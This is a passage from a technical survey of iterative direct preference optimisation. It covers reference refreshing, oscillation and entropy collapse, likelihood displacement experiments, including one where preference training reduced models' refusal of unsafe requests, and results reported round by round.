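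Mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose the labeller in the example notices the error after one round and from then on treats the odd response and ordinary text as equally good. At the next optimum, the odd response returns to 1% if the reference is fixed but stays at 6.9% if it is refreshed, because equal preferences leave the policy at its reference. To undo the error, the labeller would have to penalise the odd response by as much as the earlier labels rewarded it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) similarly argues that bias from noisy preferences enters the next round's objective through the reference.

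Random errors partly cancel when the updates from different rounds are added. If the errors are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas a consistent bias grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds. After four rounds, the typical random error is twice as large as after one, while the bias is four times as large. A judge's preference for long answers is a consistent bias if the same judge labels every round.

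He and colleagues also prove a bound on how far repeated DPO falls short of the highest possible reward. They assume a Bradley–Terry judge, a model that can represent every exact update, and bounded implicit rewards. The bound has two parts. One is proportional to β/*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. The other comes from estimating preferences with finite data, and it grows with *T* but shrinks with more pairs per round or a larger β. More rounds therefore improve the guarantee only up to a point. Momentum, which pushes each update further in the direction of the previous one, reduces the first part and increases the second.

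The comparison in this bound leaves out the KL penalty, so its optimal policy always gives the single response with the highest reward. He and colleagues count progress towards that policy as convergence, but by the definitions used here, that progress is also entropy collapse.

### Refreshing resets the margin

The compounding also shows up in the gradients. When a round starts from the previous policy and uses a copy of it as the reference, the two models give every response the same probability. Every implicit reward and every margin is then zero, however far the policy has already moved from the original model. The weight of each pair in the gradient, 1 − σ(*m*) for a margin *m*, returns to one half.

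In the example, a Bradley–Terry judge who overrates the odd response by 1 prefers it to ordinary text in σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons. The average push on the margin *m* in favour of the odd response is proportional to 0.73 − σ(*m*), so the first round ends when the margin reaches 1 and the push falls to zero. With a fixed reference, the second round starts at a margin of 1, so the average push is still zero. Refreshing the reference resets the margin to 0, where the push is 0.23, and training continues until the margin reaches 1 again.

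The change is larger for pairs with consistent labels. At a margin of 5, a pair has a weight of 0.0067. Refreshing the reference raises the weight to 0.5, about 75 times as much, although the policy's probabilities for the two responses don't change.

Li and colleagues see the reset as an advantage. They worry that the chosen responses in later, harder stages may be very unlikely under the original model. Training against a fixed reference could then produce margins so large that the gradient fades before the policy has learned the pair. Resetting the reference keeps the margins moderate and sets the KL penalty to zero at the start of each stage.

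The fading gradient is one of the few things that limit over-fitting in DPO, and resetting the reference removes that limit. The risk should be greatest when a developer resets the reference and then trains on old pairs again. Rejected responses to which the policy already assigns very low probability would regain their full weight, and Ren and Sutherland's analysis predicts the strongest squeezing for these responses. Newly generated pairs should carry less of this risk.

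### A model with adjustable reference and sampling

So far we have assumed that each response has a reward, which means that preferences form a consistent ranking. Real preferences can be circular. For example, a group of judges may prefer a thorough answer to a friendly one, a friendly answer to a brief one, and a brief answer to a thorough one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses repeated training under arbitrary pairwise preferences, for one prompt with a fixed list of *K* possible responses. It represents the preferences as a matrix *P*, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a judge prefers response *i* to response *j*.

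Two parameters between 0 and 1 describe how the current policy $\pi_t$ feeds into the next round. The first, α, sets its share in the reference, and the second, λ, sets its share in the sampling of responses for comparison:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\nu$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed base model and ν is a fixed source of responses, such as an older model. Setting α = 0 keeps the reference fixed, α = 1 refreshes it fully, and α = 0.5 gives the equal mixture in the table. At λ = 1, all the compared responses come from the current policy.

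The main analysis uses IPO, the squared-error alternative to DPO, because its optimum has an explicit formula. The paper defines β the other way round, as the inverse of the β used here. After conversion, one round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\;\exp\!\big((P\mu_t)_i/\beta\big)$$

The term $(P\mu_t)_i$ is the chance that response *i* beats a response drawn from $\mu_t$. It replaces the reward and, unlike a fixed reward, changes with the policy.

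### Circular preferences can keep the policy moving

Take three responses in a circle, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + *a*, and let the base reference and the fixed source be uniform. A policy that gives all three the same probability then stays unchanged from round to round. A policy close to it moves away and keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

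This happens because each round compares answers that the current policy generates. When the policy mostly writes thorough answers, brief answers have the highest win rate because they beat thorough ones. The next policies shift towards brief answers, which gives friendly answers the advantage, and so on.

With a fully refreshed reference, the condition holds for any β if at least some responses come from the current policy. With a fixed reference, there is a stable range of β. If judges prefer each response to the next 80% of the time (*a* = 0.3) and all responses come from the current policy, oscillation starts when β falls below 0.17. With α = 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.40.

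*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also gives a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac12 \rVert < 1$$

The expression between the double bars is the preference matrix with ½ subtracted from every entry. Its norm is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector, and is zero when every comparison is even. In the 80% circle the norm is 0.52, so a fixed reference guarantees convergence for β above 0.26. For β between 0.17 and 0.26, neither condition applies. A fully refreshed reference cannot meet the second condition unless all comparisons are even or λ is zero, and even then the left side equals 1.

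The norm is at most (*K* − 1)/2, so a simpler test that doesn't require knowing the preferences is α + λ(*K* − 1)/(4β) < 1. With a fixed reference and λ = 1, β must be above 0.75 for four responses and above about 250 for a thousand. A real language model can write far more than a thousand responses to a prompt. The test is easier to meet if most comparisons are exactly even, because *K* − 1 can then be replaced by the largest number of uneven comparisons that any one response has.

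### Consistent rankings can lead to entropy collapse

When preferences agree on a ranking, the policy settles, but possibly on very few responses. The collapse theorem assumes strong transitivity, which means that if A ranks above B and B above C, judges prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Any Bradley–Terry judge satisfies this. The theorem also requires each response to do strictly better than the next one in the ranking against at least one opponent.

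With α = 1, the policy's entropy falls in every round from some point on and tends to zero, with all the probability on the top-ranked response. With α and λ both below 1, total collapse cannot happen, but from some round onwards the top response has a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\big) - 1}$$

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest difference in win rate against the fixed source ν between neighbours in the ranking. The proof tracks the log of the ratio between two neighbours' probabilities. Each round multiplies this log ratio by α, adds 1 − α times its value under the base reference, and adds a term proportional to 1/β. Over many rounds, the 1/β terms accumulate by a factor of 1/(1 − α), as they did for the odd response.

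The bound is loose. In an example with three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a Bradley–Terry judge, a uniform reference and source, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, repeating the IPO update with a fixed reference raises the probability of the top response to 88.3%. With α = 0.5 the probability reaches 98.7%, but the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing. At α = 0.9 the bound guarantees 91.5%.

The paper concludes that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This is true for α = 1. For smaller α, the final log ratio between two neighbours is the base reference's log ratio plus the accumulated change, so the base reference's contribution does not shrink and matters less only when the change is large. For the same reason, this simple form of the bound holds only if the reference does not already favour lower-ranked responses.

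### How the results change for DPO

DPO has no such explicit formula for arbitrary preferences. The appendix of *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* replaces the win rates in the update with the rewards that best fit the sampled comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge follows that model, these rewards are the same for any sampling distribution that includes every response. The appendix also proves that for any other judge, the optimum depends on which responses the developer samples, however many comparisons the developer collects.

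The condition for oscillation has the same form as before, but the second term is sixteen times as large:

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} \ge 1$$

This makes the thresholds for β four times as high. In the 80% circle with a fixed reference, the threshold is 0.69 instead of 0.17. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, circular preferences of only 55% are enough to cause oscillation, so a fixed reference does not by itself prevent it.

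The guarantee of convergence is far harder to meet. It requires

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\mu_{\min}^2\, s} < 1$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is (1 − λ) times the smallest probability in the fixed source, and *s*, which is at most ¼, gets smaller as the fitted rewards spread out. With four equally likely responses in the source, λ = 0.5 and a fixed reference, β would have to exceed 128. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so DPO may well converge at much smaller values, but the theorem gives no assurance at the settings developers use.

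Entropy collapse occurs here too. With α = 1, the policy again converges to the top response alone. With α below 1, it comes close to this when δ/(β(1 − α)) is large, and this version of the bound explicitly includes the reference's ranking. DPO can also concentrate the policy more sharply than IPO in a single round. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, adjacent responses differ by 1 in reward but by only about 0.2 in win rate. One round of DPO at β = 0.1 from the uniform reference gives the top response more than 99.99% of the probability.

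### Simulations with human ratings

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* tests the theory on less artificial preferences using HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The simulation takes four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, it picks one of the five qualities at random and uses the function σ to turn the difference in ratings into a preference probability. The preferences can conflict because different pairs may use different qualities. This yields 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and the simulation leaves out the rest.

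Each simulation tracks four probabilities per prompt instead of using a language model. It starts with these probabilities equal and applies the update 3,000 times. In the cyclic cases under IPO, oscillations grew stronger on average as α or λ/β increased, though some cases hardly oscillated at settings where others oscillated strongly. In the transitive cases, raising either α or λ/β drove the final entropy close to zero.

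The effect of sampling was less clear. When the simulations varied β and λ separately, drawing a larger share of responses from the current policy slightly raised the final entropy in the transitive cases, under both IPO and DPO. This conflicts with the paper's general warning that such sampling increases concentration. The collapse bound does not predict a steady increase in concentration either, because it depends on λ through λ(1 − λ), which is largest at one half.

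For DPO, β mattered most, with smaller values producing stronger oscillations and lower entropy. Changing α had only a marginal effect on oscillation and a modest effect on entropy. These results suggest that even with a fixed reference, a very small β may lead to a concentrated policy.

Another set of simulations replaced the exact preference probabilities with estimates from five comparisons per pair. The general patterns remained, but DPO became erratic at aggressive settings, and different samples from the same preferences could lead to quite different paths. Most preference datasets provide fewer than five comparisons per pair.

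### What changes in real training

Real rounds usually stop before the optimum, which slows the compounding. Suppose each round covers only a quarter of the distance to its optimum, measured in log-odds. With a refreshed reference, the odd response from the first example then reaches 6.9% after four rounds, 35.5% after eight and 96.8% after sixteen. With a fixed reference and continued training of the same policy, it reaches 3.8% after four rounds and 5.8% after eight, and never passes 6.9%. If each round instead restarts from the original model, the response ends at 1.6% every time. Shu and colleagues treat incomplete rounds as deviations from the exact path, and these deviations add up in their bound on lost reward.

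The 6.9% limit under a fixed reference applies only when the labels are mixed. If they are unanimous, the margin has no finite limit, but it widens more and more slowly because the reference is never reset to restore the gradient.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports results consistent with this account from repeated DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using preference pairs meant to strengthen a personality trait, such as misanthropy. The trait grew stronger when each cycle used the previous cycle's model as both the starting point and the reference, but not when each cycle used the initial model for both. Because the starting model and the reference changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

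The small response sets are a more serious limitation. In the simulations, each of the four responses is a separate item and can appear in a comparison. Real comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If the policy assigns high implicit rewards to texts that no judge has seen, refreshing the reference carries those rewards forward too.

These models also do not explain how text becomes garbled. Under a consistent ranking, entropy collapse puts all the probability on the response that judges like best, which reduces diversity but may leave every answer fluent. In the Qwen experiment, one trait, labelled "bliss", grew much stronger with minimal loss of coherence. The text gets worse if the labels favour bad responses, as in the example of the odd response, or if the updates move probability to texts outside the comparisons. To study the second possibility, researchers have to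 track the probabilities of individual responses and tokens during training.

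## Small experiments that trace where the lost probability goes

Lost probability is easiest to follow when a problem has few enough possible responses for researchers to track them all. Rafailov and colleagues built such a problem for their study of over-optimisation. A policy moves down a tree, picking one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model picks tokens, so there are 27 possible sequences. The policy is a recurrent neural network, a simple type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time.

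The actions are numbered 0, 1 and 2. SFT used the sequences 000, 110 and 222, and preference training then used a single pair, with 110 chosen and 000 rejected. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with IPO and with sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss reaches zero at a margin of 1. They ran each method with β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, mostly to a few of them. The two sequences in the pair could lose much of their probability. The pattern was similar for every β. The DPO runs were noisy, and one at β = 0.1 seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the chosen sequence. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the noise to the fact that many policies minimise the loss equally well.

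Their proof left open whether training would reach policies that favour unseen responses, and in this experiment it did. But the design makes this result easy to reach, because the network has learned from only three sequences, whereas a pretrained language model already gives very little probability to most strings of tokens. The results appear only as plots, and the text gives no step counts or summary numbers. The sequences also have no meaning, so nobody could judge whether the ones that gained probability were better or worse than the chosen one.

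### Single-token answers in language models

Razin and colleagues ran a comparable test on three language models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer was a single token. After a short SFT stage on 1,000 such prompts, they trained on one prompt and one pair of tokens for 100 DPO steps with β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

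The table gives averages over the remaining runs. The second column is the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps. The last two columns list the tokens whose probability had risen most since the start of training. The mark ␣ stands for a leading space, since a word with a leading space is a different token from the same word without one.

| Model and pair | Largest fall | Main gains by step 5 | Main gains by step 100 |
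|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "Yes" +0.53 | "␣yes" +0.69, "yes" +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" +0.79 (4 of 5 runs) | "Sure" +0.86 |
| OLMo-1B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" +0.87 | "␣Yes" +0.60, "Yes" +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" +0.40 | "␣No" +0.44, "␣no" +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" +0.88 | "Yes" +0.71, "␣Yes" +0.19 |
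| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" +0.82 | "No" +0.84 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B was harmless because nearly all the probability went to lowercase "yes", with and without a leading space. The 0.99 was a peak reached during training. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.53 by step 5, so on average it must have started below 0.5.

The clearest harmful case occurred in OLMo-1B. Training favoured "No" over "Never", but by step 5 "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability in all eight runs. By step 25, "␣no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer in the top three in any run. In Llama-3-8B, training on "Sure" over "Yes" raised "Maybe", "Perhaps", "No" and "Never" early on, but each was a leading gainer in only one of five runs.

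In four of the six rows, the chosen token had a higher average probability at the end than at the start. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so by that definition these runs did not end in displacement. The table in their main text reports the largest falls, which makes the problem look worse than the final probabilities do.

Training Llama-3-8B without the SFT stage to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" produced the widest swing, with the probability of "Sure" falling from 0.99 to almost zero. By step 25 the probability of "␣certain" had gained 0.93, but by step 100 that of "Sure" had gained 0.99, even as the loss fell at every step.

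IPO produced similar swings in probability in some cases, even at a tenth of the learning rate. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25, and "␣no" had gained 0.94 by step 100. But when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gains of tokens with opposite meanings to the direction in which training moves the hidden embedding, $W_+ - W_-$. In all six cases, more of this vector lay at right angles to the chosen token's output vector than along it, which allows unrelated tokens to gain probability. The size of this imbalance does not predict which model will go wrong. It was by far the largest for "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B (3.14 at right angles against 0.16 along), where the chosen token, "No", gained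 the most probability.

### Full-length responses and the CHES score

Longer responses have too many possible outputs to list, so Razin and colleagues instead tested whether the CHES score, their measure of how similar a pair's hidden embeddings are, predicts which chosen responses lose probability. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score and took 512 pairs from each of five points between the lowest and highest scores. They trained each of the three models on each set for one epoch, or 16 updates.

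The score's ranking of the sets matched the results exactly. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring set and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Ranking the sets by the number of edits between the chosen and rejected responses, or by the similarity of their final embeddings, did not give this order. However, the score also depends on length, so the test does not separate the effect of similarity from that of length. The test measured probabilities and did not score any generated text.

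### Training on refusals can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues scored generated text in an experiment on safety training. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model determined which counted as better.

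After one epoch of DPO, about 12 updates, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models' rates fell similarly on held-out prompts, so the drop was not over-fitting.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the rejected refusal and can also lower that of the preferred one, as in the single-token tests. Razin and colleagues found that training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, reduced refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

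Loss of fluency does not explain the result. In one published example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote a polished one with a subject line and a friendly greeting. The judge scored only whether the model refused, so fluency problems in other responses could have gone unnoticed.

The learning rate may have made the fall larger. Razin and colleagues tried five values and kept the largest that still lowered the loss over the epoch. That rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was fifty times the rate in their other DPO experiments. A developer who used the loss to set the learning rate could make the same choice, since the loss improved while the model became less safe.

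### Filtering pairs compared with an NLL term

Razin and colleagues then tested three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second added an NLL term, which directly raises the probability of chosen responses. The third replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled refusals and compliant answers, mostly to see whether more distinct pairs would help. The table shows how the log-probability of the chosen responses changed in each case.

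| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an NLL term | +28.6 | +20.2 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −27.7 | −45.7 | Rose more than with the NLL term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | Did not fall |

Filtering gave higher refusal rates than the NLL term, even though the chosen responses still lost probability. Much of that probability presumably went to other refusals. A developer who watched only the log-probability of chosen responses would have wrongly ranked the NLL term above filtering.

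The filtered run also made fewer updates. Its 5% of the data was about 18 pairs, which fit in a single batch of 32, so it made one update, while the full run made about 12. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. None of the four conditions used an equally small random sample, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs and how much from making fewer updates.

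Training on the human-labelled pairs raised the probability of chosen responses, even though the pairs came from a varied set of models, whereas training on pairs that the policy had just generated lowered it. This makes it less clear that responses from other models are the main danger. Each human-labelled pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer, so the difference between the two responses may have mattered more than their source. Razin and colleagues also used a lower learning rate for these pairs, which could explain part of the gap.

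### Tracking fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland followed a wider range of text over much longer training. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared fourteen types of response and measured their log-probabilities at regular intervals. The types included the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, answers to other prompts, random English sentences and shuffled words.

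Over eight epochs of DPO (about 10,000 updates, assuming the batch size reported for SFT), the rejected response lost probability fastest, and its rephrased versions fell more slowly. The chosen response rose at first in several models and then fell, though more slowly than its rephrased versions. Unrelated sentences and shuffled words also became less likely. The margin between chosen and rejected responses grew throughout, so the loss did not show that nearly all the tracked text had become less likely.

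To find the missing probability, they went through each chosen response token by token. At each position they gave the model the prompt and the preceding part of the chosen response, and recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token. The sum of the logs of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 on average. For a 100-token response, this would mean that the typical probability of the model's top choice rose from 32% to 53%.

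This fits the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland also reproduced in a simple classifier with 50 classes. When they pushed down the probability of a class that started at about 0.00001, the most likely class gained probability and every other class lost some, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the most likely class instead, those three gained probability.

Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of SFT before DPO, training on the chosen responses for zero, one or ten epochs and then applying DPO at the same learning rate. The longer the SFT stage, the faster the probabilities of the tracked responses fell during DPO. They suggest that SFT strengthened squeezing by making the predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

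They tested this explanation by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO. They included both chosen and rejected responses in SFT for a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, then ran DPO as usual. The probabilities of the tracked responses fell more slowly than in the ordinary run, and the model's top choices ended with lower probabilities. After four epochs of DPO, the modified model beat the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

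### The link to repetitive text

Ren and Sutherland give little evidence that squeezing leads to repeated phrases. They print two degenerate replies and report, without a count, that such replies were less common with the modified SFT stage. They also left degenerate replies out of the win rates, so those scores don't measure the failure that the theory is meant to explain. These replies were probably rare, since the number of comparisons was only slightly below the 1,000 test prompts.

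The measurement of top choices has a similar gap, because the text before each position comes from the chosen response, not the model. A model that writes its own text can fall into a loop, where each repetition makes the next one more likely, and this test would not detect that. The rise from −113 to −63 is therefore better evidence of lost diversity than of lost fluency.

Quality declined with long training. The judges preferred the modified model after four epochs of DPO to the same model after two or six. Four epochs beat six by 63% according to GPT-3.5 and 53% according to Claude. The comparison did not include degenerate replies, so something other than repetition must have made the six-epoch answers worse.

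Researchers have since applied the same approach to other kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* uses it on image-and-text models to trace how an update on one preference pair changes the model's confidence in the responses of another. Ren extends it to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates new responses at every iteration, and derives a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before the update. Since GRPO weights its updates differently from DPO, the score would need separate testing on repeated DPO.

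### Limits for several rounds

All the DPO runs described here used one set of pairs and never refreshed the reference model. Ren and Sutherland trained for eight epochs, which is long, but this kept lowering the probability of the same rejected responses even after they had become very unlikely. They did not track training on the policy's own new responses, where squeezing should be weaker, because a fixed set of test responses is hard to use when the training responses keep changing. They expect peaked predictions to do more damage in iterative DPO, but this is a conjecture.

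Refusal rates fell even when the models had just written the training pairs, so using new pairs does not remove the risk of displacement. Over several rounds, the risk could grow if a better policy writes two similar responses to most prompts. It could also shrink, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only a third of the requests after the first round, and a second batch might therefore contain more pairs that combine a refusal with a compliant answer. Such pairs tend to have lower CHES scores, and training on them might restore the refusals. Razin and colleagues stopped after one round, so their results do not show which effect would be larger.

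The swings in the single-token tests raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the run on "Sure" over "Yes" without SFT had ended at step 25, the next round would have started from a model that almost always answered "␣certain". The tree problem could help to show whether a second round would then return to "Sure" or drift further, since researchers could rerun it with a refreshed reference and still track all 27 sequences.

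## Training runs reported round by round

Published results differ on whether a third round of DPO helps. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths problems, and its average score rose in each of three rounds. In *TIMO*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on questions about dates, durations and the order of events, and its scores fell in the second round and again in the third. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) trained a chat model as a baseline, and it improved in the second round but gained almost nothing in the third.

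In other studies, the result depended on the set-up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds with and without a penalty on long answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, varied model size and the amount of data, and *TPMM-DPO* varied the share of wrong labels.

| Run | Data per round | Reference | Source of labels | Outcome | Score after each round | Best round |
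|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| *TPMM-DPO*, Llama-3.2-3B, clean labels | 12,000 examples | Refreshed | People, then a reward model | Win rate over the SFT model | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 3 |
| The same, 10% of labels flipped | 12,000 examples | Refreshed | The same, with random flips | The same | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 2 |
| Su and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Up to 35,655 questions | Unclear | Answer key and the policy's own grades | Accuracy on time questions that need arithmetic | 63.9, 62.1, 57.8 | 1 |
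| Rashidinejad and Tian, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 20,000 prompts | Probably fixed | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | 40.0, 42.2, 42.4 | 3 |
| Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | About 7,500 questions | Probably fixed | Reward model, updated each round | Average accuracy on four maths tests | 62.7, 64.0, 65.8 | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenChat-3.5 (7B), length penalty | Unclear | Refreshed | GPT-4, then a reward model | Length-controlled win rate | 29.4, 42.1, 50.5 | 3 |
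| The same, no penalty | Unclear | Refreshed | The same | The same | 29.6 (round 1), 45.5 (round 3) | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 11,000 pairs | Unclear | None; see below | Score on real users' requests | 46.3, 46.2 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | About 4,000 pairs | Unclear | None; see below | The same | 51.8, 56.6 | 2 |

Scores are best compared within a row, because most rows use different tests. In six of the nine rows, the last round scored best, so more rounds may have raised the score further.

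### Three rounds with noisy labels

*TPMM-DPO*, from May 2026, gives the most direct evidence on noisy labels. The experiment began with Llama-3.2-3B after SFT on 10,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The first DPO round used human comparisons from that dataset. After each round, the new policy answered the training prompts, and the reward model UltraRM-13B scored the answers to form the next pairs. Each round lasted one epoch with β = 0.1.

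To simulate noise, the experimenters swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. A separate model, GPT-4.1-nano, then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model, so 50% means no change. The last column comes from runs with a different kind of reference model, described below.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary runs, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Merged reference, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
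|---:|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

With clean labels, the win rate rose in every round, though by less each time. With 10% of the labels flipped, it peaked at 61.5% in the second round and then fell to 59.7%. That drop could be chance, because a win rate on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Two other measures of the same run fell more clearly. The win rate on 1,000 prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers fell from 28.7% to 23.4%.

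UltraRM's average score for the policy's answers also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589, close to the SFT model's 0.582. This score is not an independent measure of quality, because UltraRM had labelled the pairs. But if the policy had learned to exploit UltraRM's mistakes, the score should have kept rising while true quality fell, so the drop suggests that the answers got worse for another reason.

It is unclear why 10% noise should reverse the progress. Random flips make a preference look weaker without changing its direction. If UltraRM always scores one response higher, flipping 10% of the labels lowers the best margin from infinity to log 9, or 2.2, which should slow training and even limit over-fitting. The drop in round 3 may come from chance errors in a finite set of pairs, with the refreshed reference carrying those errors into the next round.

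Flipping half the labels removes their information. Three rounds of training on these labels left the win rate about where it started, so repeating DPO with a refreshed reference did little harm by itself. This is a weak test of drift because random updates largely cancel out and may hardly have moved the policy.

*TPMM-DPO* treats the run with 70% of labels flipped as a sign that noise accumulates. But at that level most labels favour the worse response, so successful training on them would lower the win rate. It is more interesting to compare this run with the 30% run, where 70% of the labels are right. If quality were as easy to gain as to lose, the two win rates would move away from 50% by equal amounts. After three rounds, the 30% run had gained 3.2 points and the 70% run had lost 7.2.

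### A reference merged from earlier policies

The remedy in *TPMM-DPO* is a reference model whose parameters are a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. To set the weights, a short training step holds the policies fixed and looks for the mixture that most favours chosen responses over rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the weight over several policies. The merged model is the reference for the next round.

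With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% and the length-controlled rate from 23.4% to 38.8%. A plain average of the policies, with no learned weights, gave win rates of 62.4% in round 2 and 63.7% in round 3. The 68.4% is the best result from six sizes of the bonus, so it is probably a little high, but the other five sizes gave between 63.0% and 67.1%, all above the ordinary run.

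Merging helped almost as much with clean labels as with noisy ones, so it must do more than limit the effect of noise. In the theory of many rounds, a reference that keeps part of the original model limits the total change. The clean run may therefore have moved too far, or in a poor direction, even while its win rate was rising. The theory applies only loosely here, because averaging parameters differs from averaging log-probabilities.

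A variant called rDPO, which corrects for the noise by adjusting the loss for the expected share of flipped labels, also did better than any round of ordinary DPO at that noise level, reaching 65.9%.

### Answers that grow longer

Length bias is easier to see because it is visible in the answers. Liu and colleagues started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Their first round used the top two responses to each prompt in Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4. In later rounds, the policy wrote two answers per prompt and a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. Each round started from the previous policy and used it as the reference.

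From the second round on, they added a length term to the margin *m*:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here |*y*| is a response's length in tokens, and α was 0.02. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 2. At the start of a round, when *m* is zero, this reduces the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. Pairs in which the chosen response is also the shorter one therefore influence training most.

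| | Start | One round | Three rounds, no penalty | Three rounds, penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, plain win rate | 12.4% | 30.4% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 17.7% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 13.0% | 22.1% | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 7.02 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,376 | about 2,060 | about 5,600 | 2,045 |

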